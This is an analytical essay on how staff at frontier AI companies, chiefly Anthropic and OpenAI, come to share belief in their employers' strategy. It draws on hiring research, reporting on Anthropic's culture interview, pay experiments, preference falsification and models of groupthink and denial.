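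Other tests found little evidence of selection. In the experiment in *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs that the researchers measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked at who stays in an organisation and found no support for the idea that it becomes more uniform. So the evidence for the hiring step is better than the evidence that misfits leave.

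None of these studies measured what people believed about their employer's strategy. Selection on belief could well be stronger than selection on personality, because AI companies state their beliefs publicly and some test candidates' commitment to their mission in interviews. An engineer who thinks the company endangers everyone also has a stronger reason to stay away than a shy engineer who would be working among extraverts.

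### Why managers hire people who agree with them

Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, showed that managers have a more ordinary reason than vanity or insecurity to prefer recruits with similar views, and that shared beliefs often arise without anybody intending them.

In a simple example, a manager has to leave an important decision to an employee. The manager thinks plan A has an 80% chance of success and plan B only 40%. Of two equally skilled candidates, one agrees and the other thinks plan B is better. Each would choose the plan they believed in, so by the manager's own estimates, hiring the one who agrees doubles the chance of success. If success is worth $10 million, agreement is worth $4 million, and the manager should prefer that candidate even to a somewhat more talented one who disagrees. The candidate who prefers plan B makes the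 same calculation and looks for a company pursuing plan B.

The gain exists only in the manager's estimates. If both plans really have a 60% chance, the manager has given up talent for nothing. An AI company's leaders may likewise hire people who share their view of safety because they expect those people to make better decisions about it, and everyone involved may believe this is sensible.

In Van den Steen's model, beliefs also converge because the manager directs what the organisation tries, which shapes what its members learn together. Staff at a company that has never paused model training for a year, for example, would have no first-hand experience of what a pause does. He finds that shared beliefs are strongest among people in the most important jobs. Agreement is also stronger at companies that are older, have done well, leave big decisions to their staff and have a manager with firm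 opinions. Apart from age, this describes Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. If the model applies to them, agreement should be strongest among the senior staff whose opinions outsiders hear most.

Van den Steen also shows that a company's success may produce its staff's shared belief in the mission, rather than result from it. This weakens the argument of people who defend the strategy by crediting the company's success to that belief, as some do.

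### What "fit" meant at elite firms

The best detailed account of how interviewers choose people like themselves comes from other well-paid professions. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at top American law firms, investment banks and consultancies between 2006 and 2008. She also spent nine months in the recruiting department of one firm, which did not let her sit in on interviews, but she heard evaluators discuss the candidates afterwards and watched them decide.

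More than half of Rivera's interviewees said cultural fit was the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant shared hobbies, background and manner. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", judging whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. Rivera also showed some of them invented CVs. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected one candidate, Blake, because he listed lacrosse, squash and crew, while a personnel manager at an upmarket investment bank picked him for his lacrosse. At the firm where Rivera worked, one candidate did well on the test case, but a manager argued against him because he was too fond of eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film, and the firm did not invite him back.

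The evaluators were open about their reasons. They worked long hours and wanted colleagues who could be friends. Their firms also lost many new recruits within a few years, and managers thought people who fitted in would stay longer. They wanted diversity of sex and race, but tended to see a shared personality among staff as a success.

Rivera's study shows that capable employers can put similarity ahead of skill and regard this as good hiring, but the similarity she found was in leisure and style. People who share hobbies could still disagree about AI. Rivera also cites a finding by the sociologist Michèle Lamont that is closer to selection on ideas. Scholars awarding prestigious fellowships were more likely to recommend proposals on topics similar to their own research. Rivera's evaluators also described their work as "not rocket science", so they felt free to choose among qualified candidates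 on other grounds. But an AI company competing for one of a few people with a rare skill may have to overlook a poor fit.

### How pay changes who applies

Very high pay should weaken selection for belief. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, suppose salaries rise enough to attract everyone with an estimate above zero, instead of only those above +1. The number who join rises from 23 to 159, and their average estimate falls from +1.4 to +0.5. If pay is high enough to attract everyone with an estimate above −1, then 500 people join and their average estimate is −0.2, which means the average employee thinks the company does slightly more harm than good.

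Experiments on recruitment for public service support part of this prediction. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, randomly varied the leaflets that the charity BRAC used to recruit part-time health workers in Ugandan villages. The leaflets mentioned earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), up to 30,000, or at least 7,000. All three were true, because earnings varied widely. *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports three applicants per vacancy with the highest figure and two with the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. After two years, those recruited with the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest, and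 had performed worse.

Readers of the high-pay leaflet were also about 7 percentage points more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of helping the community. Deserranno concluded that high pay made the job look less worthwhile and so put off the most socially motivated candidates. If an AI company makes its staff rich, some people who worry about AI may likewise stop believing what it says about its mission.

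In other places, better rewards had no such drawback. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied recruitment for public-sector jobs in Mexico with randomly varied salaries. Higher wages attracted more able applicants and did not reduce their motivation for public work. According to J-PAL, these applicants also had higher previous earnings.

An experiment in Zambia helps explain the difference. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied the posters for a new government health job. The posters stressed helping the community in some districts and career prospects in others. The career posters attracted applicants who were on average more talented and less concerned for others, but the most talented applicants showed the same concern for others whichever poster they saw. Talented people have good alternatives,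 so they apply for a modest health job only if they care about it. The selection panels mostly chose talented people, and those recruited through the career posters made 29% more household visits. The share of underweight children in the places they served fell by 25%.

The researchers had also told all recruits the same things about careers once they joined, so the different posters affected performance by changing who applied. Ashraf and colleagues' point about alternatives also applies to AI companies, although the recruits' health jobs paid a few hundred dollars a month and concern for others is not the same as belief in a company's strategy. A leading AI researcher may have offers from several companies that would all make her rich, so she can largely ignore pay and choose the company whose argument she finds most convincing. Someone whose next-best offer is an ordinary salary may join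 for the pay. High pay could therefore bring in many people who are indifferent to the strategy, while the most sought-after researchers remain believers.

People who joined Anthropic in its first years could not have known what their shares would be worth, so belief probably played a larger part in their decision than it does for someone joining after the share sale. These early staff also have the largest holdings now. So a survey might well find that employees with the most shares believe most strongly in the strategy, even if the shares had no effect on anyone's judgement.

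### Do the people who join know more?

A supporter can reply that the conclusion is built into the example of the 1,000 researchers. The true value is set at −1 and everyone has equally good information, so anyone optimistic enough to join must be wrong. In real life nobody knows the true value, and the people who join may be more optimistic because they understand AI better. Doctors and astrologers both believe in their fields more than the public does, partly because believers are more likely to join. Only the doctors are right, so selection alone does not show whether a group's beliefs are mistaken.

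The reply has some merit for AI companies. Their staff see unreleased models and internal safety tests, and they know what their colleagues do when something goes wrong. Someone who has watched a safety team at work may know better than any outsider whether it is competent. But employees have no special access to events at other companies, which largely determine whether their own company's existence makes its rivals more careful or merely faster.

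Most people also gain inside knowledge only after they join, so it cannot be why they joined. If they were already convinced, what they learned later may or may not have supported their view. Optimism that comes from error should fade with new evidence. Suppose each of the 23 researchers who joined receives a second estimate, independent of the first and equally reliable. The second estimates will average −1, because they had no effect on who joined. If the researchers weight both estimates equally, their average view falls from +1.4 to +0.2, and a third estimate lowers it to −0.2. The average view of people who joined because they had better information should not fall in this way.

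A survey of current staff could miss the decline. After the second estimate, about 8 of the 23 would think the project does harm. If those 8 resigned, the average among the rest would be +0.5, and staff would seem to have kept much of their confidence. A fair survey would have to follow everyone who joined in a given year, including those who left. Even then, steady belief would be hard to interpret, because motivated reasoning or years of pitching could sustain it without support from the evidence.

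Better information should also persuade outsiders. If employees are confident because of internal test results, independent researchers who see the same results, including sceptics, should move towards their view. If the sceptics see everything and hardly change their minds, the employees' confidence probably has another source. Some of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish, but a company can show it confidentially to a few outsiders, provided it does not choose only people who already agree with it.

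Another check is to compare how well staff and equally skilled outsiders forecast rivals' safety practices, using the bets suggested earlier. If the staff do better, they know something about the company's influence that outsiders do not. Predicting the next model's abilities well would show only that staff understand the technology, which pessimists about the strategy may understand just as well.

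## How AI companies screen for belief in the mission

Hiring is the step in Schneider's three-step cycle that a company controls most directly. Before making an offer, it can try to find out whether a candidate accepts its strategy. Among the frontier AI companies, Anthropic's attempt to do this is the best documented. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, which tests values and commitment to the mission rather than skill. Its president, Daniela Amodei, says it has done so "since day one".

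### Anthropic's culture interview

The fullest account comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*. A nominated employee conducts the interview and asks the candidate to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it. One applicant also recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic one day abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons, sending its shares to zero. A former employee said that interviewers have suggested questions but no full script, which could explain why other applicants remember a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said interviewers did not ask the question about shares in the past. Posts on Blind, a site where people discuss employers anonymously, suggest that interviewers were using it by 2025.

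Former employees told The Washington Post that even candidates for back-office and policy jobs had this interview, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes the newspaper's article at length. The Post also saw a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager described it to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The joke is weak evidence of what interviewers look for, though the manager evidently knew how the process could seem to an outsider.

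The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic* reports that the interview carries more weight than its equivalent at most firms, where it mainly checks that candidates can work with others. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed. Applicants may pass without getting through unscathed, however, and recruiters like to make their company sound selective. The same engineer said that Anthropic's recruiters ask former colleagues and friends of many candidates about the candidates' character.

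Anthropic told candidates on its careers page, *Join the team*, in 2025 that the mission "is what we're all here for" and is the final arbiter in decisions. Candidates cannot negotiate their pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026).

### An easy answer to fake

Anyone who prepares for the interview can guess the right answer to the question about the shares. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to Fore, and the founder of one coaching company says that spending a few thousand dollars could lead to a salary $200,000 higher. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering experienced software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, plus shares.

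A costly signal is an act that shows what someone believes because it would be too expensive for a person who did not believe it. For a hiring test to work in this way, it has to satisfy

cost to a believer < value of the job < cost to a non-believer

The question about the shares does not meet the second half of this condition. A candidate who cares only about money can give the wanted answer with some coaching and a little discomfort, and the job is worth far more to them than avoiding that trouble.

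An interview question about the mission quickly loses its value once candidates learn what to say. As an invented example, suppose 60% of candidates believe in the mission, and 95% of those believers give a good answer. If only 30% of the other candidates can fake one, about 83% of those who pass are believers. If coaching raises that 30% to 80%, believers make up 64% of those who pass, barely more than the 60% before the interview.

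The question may also penalise honesty. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly answered that they would not welcome a fall to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a business that lasts. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If interviewers regularly mark down such replies, they reject honest people with mixed motives in favour of more cynical people who have worse motives but know what to say.

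Even a sincere answer is a poor guide to how a candidate will feel later, because she does not own the shares yet. An engineer could honestly say in 2023 that she would accept losing everything, then find three years later that she minds losing $20 million very much.

The State of AI, a website, cites research in which structured interviews were the best single predictor of job performance, mostly because every candidate gets the same questions in the same order and interviewers use a fixed scale. Interviewers who work from suggestions lose some of that consistency. But the research measured job performance, not sincerity, and interviewers who can choose their own follow-up questions can make a rehearsed answer harder to keep up. Asking former colleagues is probably the most useful part of Anthropic's process, because they have watched the candidate for years and coaching can't change what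 they saw.

### Pledges and refused offers

One developer quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* argues that nobody can really test conviction while pay is this high. That is roughly true of interview questions, but a company could learn something by asking recruits to give up part of their pay.

Anthropic may once have screened recruits for belief in its mission. Ivan Vendrov, who joined in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and said all the co-founders had done so. He found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. This is one person's memory of a conversation four years earlier, and other recruits may have had a different experience.

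A binding pledge to give shares to charity would be a far better signal than an interview answer. Suppose Anthropic offers a recruit $3 million in shares, while a rival offers $1.5 million and the same salary. Without a pledge, a recruit who only wants money prefers Anthropic. If Anthropic required a pledge of two-thirds of the shares, that recruit would keep only $1 million and should choose the rival. A recruit who values a dollar given to charity at half a dollar kept would value Anthropic's offer at $2 million and still join.

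But people give up nothing by making a promise they can quietly drop, and Vendrov does not say whether his was binding. If recruits suspect that the job depends on making the promise, even the least charitable will make it.

A pledge also tests generosity, which is different from belief in the strategy. Someone who thought Anthropic did slightly more harm than good might join anyway to earn money for malaria nets. That plan was more attractive because in 2025 the company offered to match employees' donations of shares one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. A recruit granted $3 million in shares could give away $750,000 and have Anthropic add the same amount.

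Refusing a rival's offer is another possible signal of belief in the mission. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was personally recruiting researchers for Meta's new superintelligence group. Amodei said many of his employees had turned Meta down, even though he would not match its pay (Burleigh 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). According to OODA Loop, he thought matching would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached. His policy makes the refusals more informative, because employees could not use an offer from Meta to get a raise.

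However, the people who refused may not have given up any money. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at more than $1 trillion when it went public twenty months later. Even after dilution by new shares, a holding worth $10 million at the first date was probably worth well over $100 million at the second. Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, but an employee who expected AI to transform the economy had reason to hope for it.

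Researchers also have other reasons to stay. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), the best of them care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Refusing an offer from Meta is good evidence that someone preferred Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that they think either company should be building AI.

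Amodei asks recruits to tell rival companies why they declined, but this doesn't screen anyone because he asks only after they have accepted Anthropic's offer. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei described the task at a 2024 conference as writing a document with a list of reasons. A recruit who came for the money has reason to name a responsible practice instead, so rivals may overestimate how much Anthropic's principles attract people. Writing the list may also affect the recruit, because it resembles the one-sided preparation that shifted the debaters' beliefs and comes just as the recruit starts the job.

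### Concern about AI, loyalty and dissent

Even if Anthropic could detect every insincere answer, it would still be unclear what kind of person the interview selects. In the question about the shares, the company stops for safety's sake and the employee has to accept the loss. A candidate who fears AI could sincerely accept that loss, and so could one who would go along with anything Anthropic's leaders decided. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to ask what the candidate would do if the leaders pressed on with something the candidate thought unsafe. None of the applicants in Mills's account mentions such a question.

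The Next Web refers to reports that interviewers probe whether candidates fear the technology enough. Fear was not a strict requirement in the early days. Vendrov remembers a lunch at which someone said that everyone was there because they were worried about "x-risk" (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Vendrov decided to join when a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. He seems to have wanted to work where he could have influence, a motive distinct from both fear and money.

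Anthropic says it values disagreement. Its head of growth says the company encourages staff to challenge Amodei openly on Slack, according to the news item *‘Argue with Dario’*. The Post's reporters, who interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, found that its staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Both beliefs are close to premises of the strategy. Staff could argue with Amodei every week about which model to release, and when, without questioning either one.

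Van den Steen's theory would predict this combination, because managers gain when subordinates point out mistakes but not when subordinates doubt the aim, even if those doubts might be useful to everyone else.

The interview does not keep out everyone who will later object. Jacob Coxon, who put his fear of AI above loyalty to the firm and resigned in protest, presumably passed it. His departure left one fewer such person on the staff.

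Anthropic could test for dissent more directly by asking candidates to make the best case that the company should not exist, or to say what evidence would make them resign. Coaches would soon prepare candidates for these questions too, but the preparation would at least teach them the strongest objections. In the lawsuit experiment, listing the weaknesses of their own side made people less biased.

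### How the other companies recruit

OpenAI once made commitment to its mission part of how it graded staff. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that its career ladder for technical employees included expectations about its charter, a 2018 statement of principles. People on the lower levels had to understand and internalise the charter. Those higher up had to make sure their team's projects followed it, and the most senior had to hold others to it. Managers who see someone's work for a year can judge commitment better than an interviewer can in an hour. But tying pay to agreement also gives people a reason to profess it, and they may come to believe what they repeatedly profess.

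By 2025 OpenAI was trying to keep staff from accepting job offers from Meta. In a memo that Wired obtained, Altman told staff that missionaries would beat mercenaries. He also said that OpenAI's shares had far more room to rise than Meta's, and that the company was reviewing pay across its research organisation. He evidently did not expect the mission alone to keep everyone.

In *‘Missionaries vs Mercenaries’*, Parekh places OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta towards the mercenary end because their people move so often. But frequent moves are ambiguous evidence, because someone who takes a mission seriously has more reason to leave a company that seems to betray it. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI largely because they distrusted its leaders on safety.

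Google DeepMind long attracted people with the chance to do science. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer says that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The lab also tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Many of its longest-serving researchers may therefore never have chosen its current strategy, because they joined a research lab that only later made commercial competition its main business.

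Meta has competed mainly with money and computing power. Axios reports that several of the researchers it recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. In February 2026, many xAI employees announced that they were leaving (Axios, 2026). There is little public evidence on whether DeepMind, Meta or xAI tests candidates' beliefs. Reporters have written much more about Anthropic's interviews, partly because the company talks so much about its mission, so the difference between Anthropic and these companies may be smaller than it looks.

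### From forty people to more than 5,000

About forty people worked in Anthropic's office when Vendrov arrived. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff and others familiar with it told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

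Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI staff through public information, estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, at least 60% of these staff joined within the past year, and at least 84% within the past two. Recent hires will increasingly conduct the company's culture interviews unless it reserves that task for longer-serving staff.

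The mix of jobs has changed too. Fore reports that of more than 500 openings in August 2026, about 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. Salespeople can care about AI risk, but few will have come through the AI safety community, where the first recruits had spent years discussing it.

A source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. The engineer Gergely Orosz replied that this was an odd complaint from the company that reportedly pays the most. Axios also found that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, while others expected AI to take over much of their work and wanted to earn as much as possible first. Such people have good reason to prepare thoroughly for a culture interview. The rise in Anthropic's shares made screening more necessary,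 but it also gave candidates more reason to fake belief in the mission.

Selling shares to the public may ease this problem a little. People who join now will probably receive shares at close to the market price, so they cannot expect the gains that made people hired in 2023 rich.

Figures on who stays seem at first to show that Anthropic's recruits are unusually committed. The most widely cited come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of some 650 million people. Zeki's figures are newer but measure something else:

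| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Zeki's ratios cover research and engineering staff in 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. The ratios depend on how fast a company hires as well as on how many people leave. A firm that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 2 if it hires 200 and 20 if it hires 2,000, even if its staff are no more loyal. A rough correction using Zeki's growth rates suggests that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount in a year and OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, about 21%. The gap is still large, but the growth rates are averages since 2022 and may not match 2025.

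SignalFire's percentages are a better measure of who stays, but they cover people hired before most of Anthropic's growth. These people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had hired so few people by then that its lead of two percentage points over DeepMind amounts to a handful of people. DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its hires by offering interesting research, without being known for a screen like Anthropic's.

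Staying is also weak evidence of belief when the shares are rising. Employees usually receive their shares in instalments and give up the rest if they leave early, so a cynic would stay for them as readily as a believer.

Moves between companies are a little more informative. Fortune (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's appeal to safety may have drawn some of them, but so may the prospects of a fast-growing start-up. According to Nolan, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, and 21% went to Meta, which had made no comparable appeal to safety.

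## Doubt, indifference and silence among staff

Someone who stays at an AI company and repeats its reasons for building AI looks like a supporter, whatever they privately think. Suppose that in a company of 100 people, 35 believe in the strategy, 40 have never formed a view and 25 think it is a mistake, but only five of those 25 say so. If friends ask all 100 why the company should exist, the other 95 will give the company's reasons. Support will look nearly unanimous, although only 35 people believe in the strategy. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI company.

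### A job like any other

An OpenAI employee described this kind of indifference in an online discussion about how responsible people can end up working for an irresponsible company. Another participant was amazed that most staff at AI companies apparently did not take their leaders' warnings of extinction seriously, and asked whether a taboo kept colleagues from discussing it. The employee thought this was normal, and said that the average Amazon worker probably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones either. In the employee's view, most people anywhere treat their job as just a job, and care about their pay, their families, and whether they enjoy the work and like their colleagues. Even without a taboo, they would not settle deep philosophical disagreements with the person at the next desk.

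The employee also blamed growth. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year the employee had been there, and recruits from Google or Amazon brought those companies' habits and tended to stick together.

One participant objected that AI is different from delivery drones because a catastrophe would affect the staff too. But people can fail to form an opinion, or to act on one, even about something that matters enormously to them. An engineer has little practical reason to work out a view of the strategy if that view will hardly change what happens.

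This is one person's guess about colleagues, and OpenAI may be unusual. The same employee said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Indifference may be rarer at Anthropic, which tests recruits' commitment to its mission, though interviews are a poor way to detect indifference in candidates who have prepared.

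### Doubters who keep quiet

People who have doubts may hide them. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which he defines as selecting "a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted from his book in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). His 1991 article *Now out of Never* uses the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them. Many of them had despised their governments but kept quiet, so they misled each other about the chance of a successful uprising.

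Silence can turn into open objection suddenly. Suppose a company has 40 silent doubters. The first will object openly once one colleague has, the second once two have, and so on. Nobody will go first, so they all stay silent. Then the company hires someone who objects regardless. The first doubter joins in, which is enough for the second, and soon all 41 are objecting. But if the second doubter had needed to hear three objections, the process would have stopped at two people. Private opinion is almost identical in both cases, but the company would seem to be in revolt in the first and to have only a couple of malcontents in the second.

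Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike hiding their preferences and suffer for it to varying degrees. Speaking up is much less risky at an AI company than in a dictatorship. A good researcher can find another well-paid job, and Anthropic encourages staff to argue with its chief executive. But a researcher who speaks up may risk her friendships, her influence over projects and the shares she has not yet received.

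An employee who doubts the strategy may also keep quiet because objecting alone would achieve little, since the company can give her work to someone else. If all the doubters refused together, the company might have to change course, but none of them knows how many others there are. A company can therefore take a risk that most of its staff would prefer it not to take.

Some staff voice their doubts publicly and stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So at least someone senior can be frank about the danger and keep a career at Anthropic. The company's treatment of an employee who publicly said it should not exist would be better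 evidence of how free staff are to question the strategy.

Vendrov kept his doubts from his colleagues and partly from himself. Within about a month of joining Anthropic, he could not see how its safety research would work on much more capable models, and he thought the uses it was pursuing, such as automating customer support, were boring. He set these doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but, he writes, "I can't win any of the arguments". He decided that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

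Losing an argument is weaker evidence of being wrong when the other side has had more practice, and Anthropic's staff had probably spent more time defending the company's approach than Vendrov had spent attacking it. Leaders who answer every criticism persuasively may also make it harder to remain a critic, even if their answers are wrong.

Vendrov, who had a junior role for a few months, relies on old memories and gives only the gist of conversations. He warns that he chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he could describe them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. His early doubts were more about whether the work mattered than about whether Anthropic made the world more dangerous.

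### How denial spreads through a group

Colleagues can also make a doubt more painful to hold. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it and stops work, or explains it away and carries on. Nobody has private information, so people learn nothing about the project by watching each other.

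What finally happens to each person is worth

*θ* × [*α* × own work + (1 − *α*) × colleagues' average work]

A person's work counts as 1 if they carry on and 0 if they stop. *θ* is the value of the project, which is negative if carrying on does harm, and *α* is the share of a person's fate that depends on their own work. Carrying on takes effort. Until the outcome is known, people feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect.

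Suppose everyone starts out 95% sure the project is good. If everyone carries on, each person gains 4 if the project is good and loses 8 if it is bad, with 2 of that loss coming from their own work and 6 from their colleagues'. The effort subtracts 0.5, and hope or dread is worth half the outcome a person expects.

Now bad news arrives, and an engineer's colleagues all face it and stop. If she stops too, she ends up with 0. If she explains the news away, hoping for a gain of 4 is worth 2 to her, but she loses 0.5 in effort and later loses 2 through her own work. Her total is −0.5, so she is better off facing the truth.

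If her colleagues all explain the news away, facing the truth is much worse. She will lose 6 because of them, and she loses another 3 to dreading it, for a total of −9. If she joins them in denial, she loses 8 in the end and 0.5 to the effort, but she feels hopeful in the meantime. Her hope is a little weaker than before, because she knows that she habitually explains bad news away, so she can't treat its absence as proof that all is well. She falls back on her original 95%, expects a gain of 3.4, and gets 1.7 from hoping for it. Her total is −6.8, which is 2.2 better than facing the truth.

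| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the news | 0 | −9 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −6.8 |

The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either realism or denial, because each person prefers to do what the rest of the group is doing. A group can remain in denial even though everyone would be better off if they all stopped.

Denial doesn't spread to everyone when colleagues' persistence helps. Suppose a good project gives each person a benefit of 4 and a disappointing one still gives 1, with half of that coming from the person's own work, and the two are equally likely at first. Effort subtracts 1.2, and hope adds a quarter of the expected outcome. When disappointing news arrives, someone whose colleagues face it gains 0.3 by denying it. But if her colleagues all deny it and keep working, she gets 0.5 from their work anyway, which makes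 the truth easier to bear, and she would lose 0.2 by denying it. Denial therefore benefits a person only while it is uncommon, so some people deny the news and others face it. The group here would be better off if everyone denied it, since each person would end up with about 0.4 instead of nothing. Bénabou calls this kind of optimism group morale and gives sports teams as an example.

If building AI is a mistake, working at an AI company resembles the first example, because colleagues who carry on make things worse even for those who have recognised the mistake. Bénabou predicts that collective denial is more likely when people have more at stake in the group and fewer ways out. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have done so at nearly any time.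 An AI engineer can sell her shares and resign, but resigning doesn't relieve all of her dread because she can't escape the effects of what the companies build.

Bénabou also shows that beliefs tend to spread from managers to workers, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt the workers more than the workers' mistakes hurt the manager. On this theory, leaders who talk openly about the danger of AI should help their staff face it, so any collective denial at Anthropic or OpenAI is more likely to be about the company's own part in that danger.

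The model also explains why groups treat dissenters badly even when protecting them would benefit the group. Once people have put in their effort, a colleague who reminds them of the bad news only spoils their hopes. Before the bad news arrives, the group should therefore commit to protecting dissent. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, complained in its *Call on AI Companies* that five of the six companies it looked at had not even published their whistleblowing policies. Employees may still have had good protections that outsiders couldn't see.

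All of this is theory. Bénabou collected case studies of disasters at NASA, Enron and several banks that seem to fit the model, but noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. The model also assumes that anyone willing to face the bad news can see it plainly, but the case against the strategy is not that clear.

### Distrust of rivals

People may recognize some of their motivated beliefs only after they leave the group. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he did not fully appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He resigned in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

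He argues that Anthropic's reason for pushing AI forward gives its staff an incentive to distrust other companies. The less they trust OpenAI or China to lead, the stronger the case for staying ahead. If they came to think better of their rivals, they would have to feel worse about their own work, which is especially hard for people who see themselves as altruists.

Whether racing is worthwhile can depend on how justified this distrust is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic leads and 20% if a rival does. Suppose also that racing makes Anthropic 30 percentage points more likely to lead, which cuts the risk by 3 points, but that the extra speed adds 2 points. Racing then lowers the total risk by 1 point. If the rival's true figure is 15%, the greater chance of leading cuts the risk by only 1.5 points, so racing raises the total by half a point. An employee who wants to keep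 working on the most advanced models has a motive to believe the 20% figure.

Staff's distrust of rival companies can be justified even when it is convenient. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders before Anthropic existed, so a need to defend the company can't have been the original cause, although it may have kept the distrust alive. A better test of motivated reasoning is how staff respond to new evidence about rivals. OpenAI, for example, recently decided to publish a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text, to help the industry agree on a pace. Zarkesh sees this as a conciliatory gesture, but allows that OpenAI may favour a limit based on that measure because it would suit its own position. Staff who dismiss every such gesture are probably defending a conclusion they have already reached.

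Coxon similarly complained to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. He had come from OpenAI and still owned shares in it, which gave him a small reason to view it favorably. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

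Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise and that its chief executive cares immensely about the world, so his account is not a hostile one. But he reached his present view after hundreds of conversations with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and these groups have shared assumptions of their own. He probably came to see some of his old group's bias more clearly while also absorbing some of a new group's.

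### What letters and petitions show

The largest public display of staff support at an AI company came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. At least 725 of about 770 employees (94%) signed a letter in which they attacked the board's competence and threatened to quit unless he returned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

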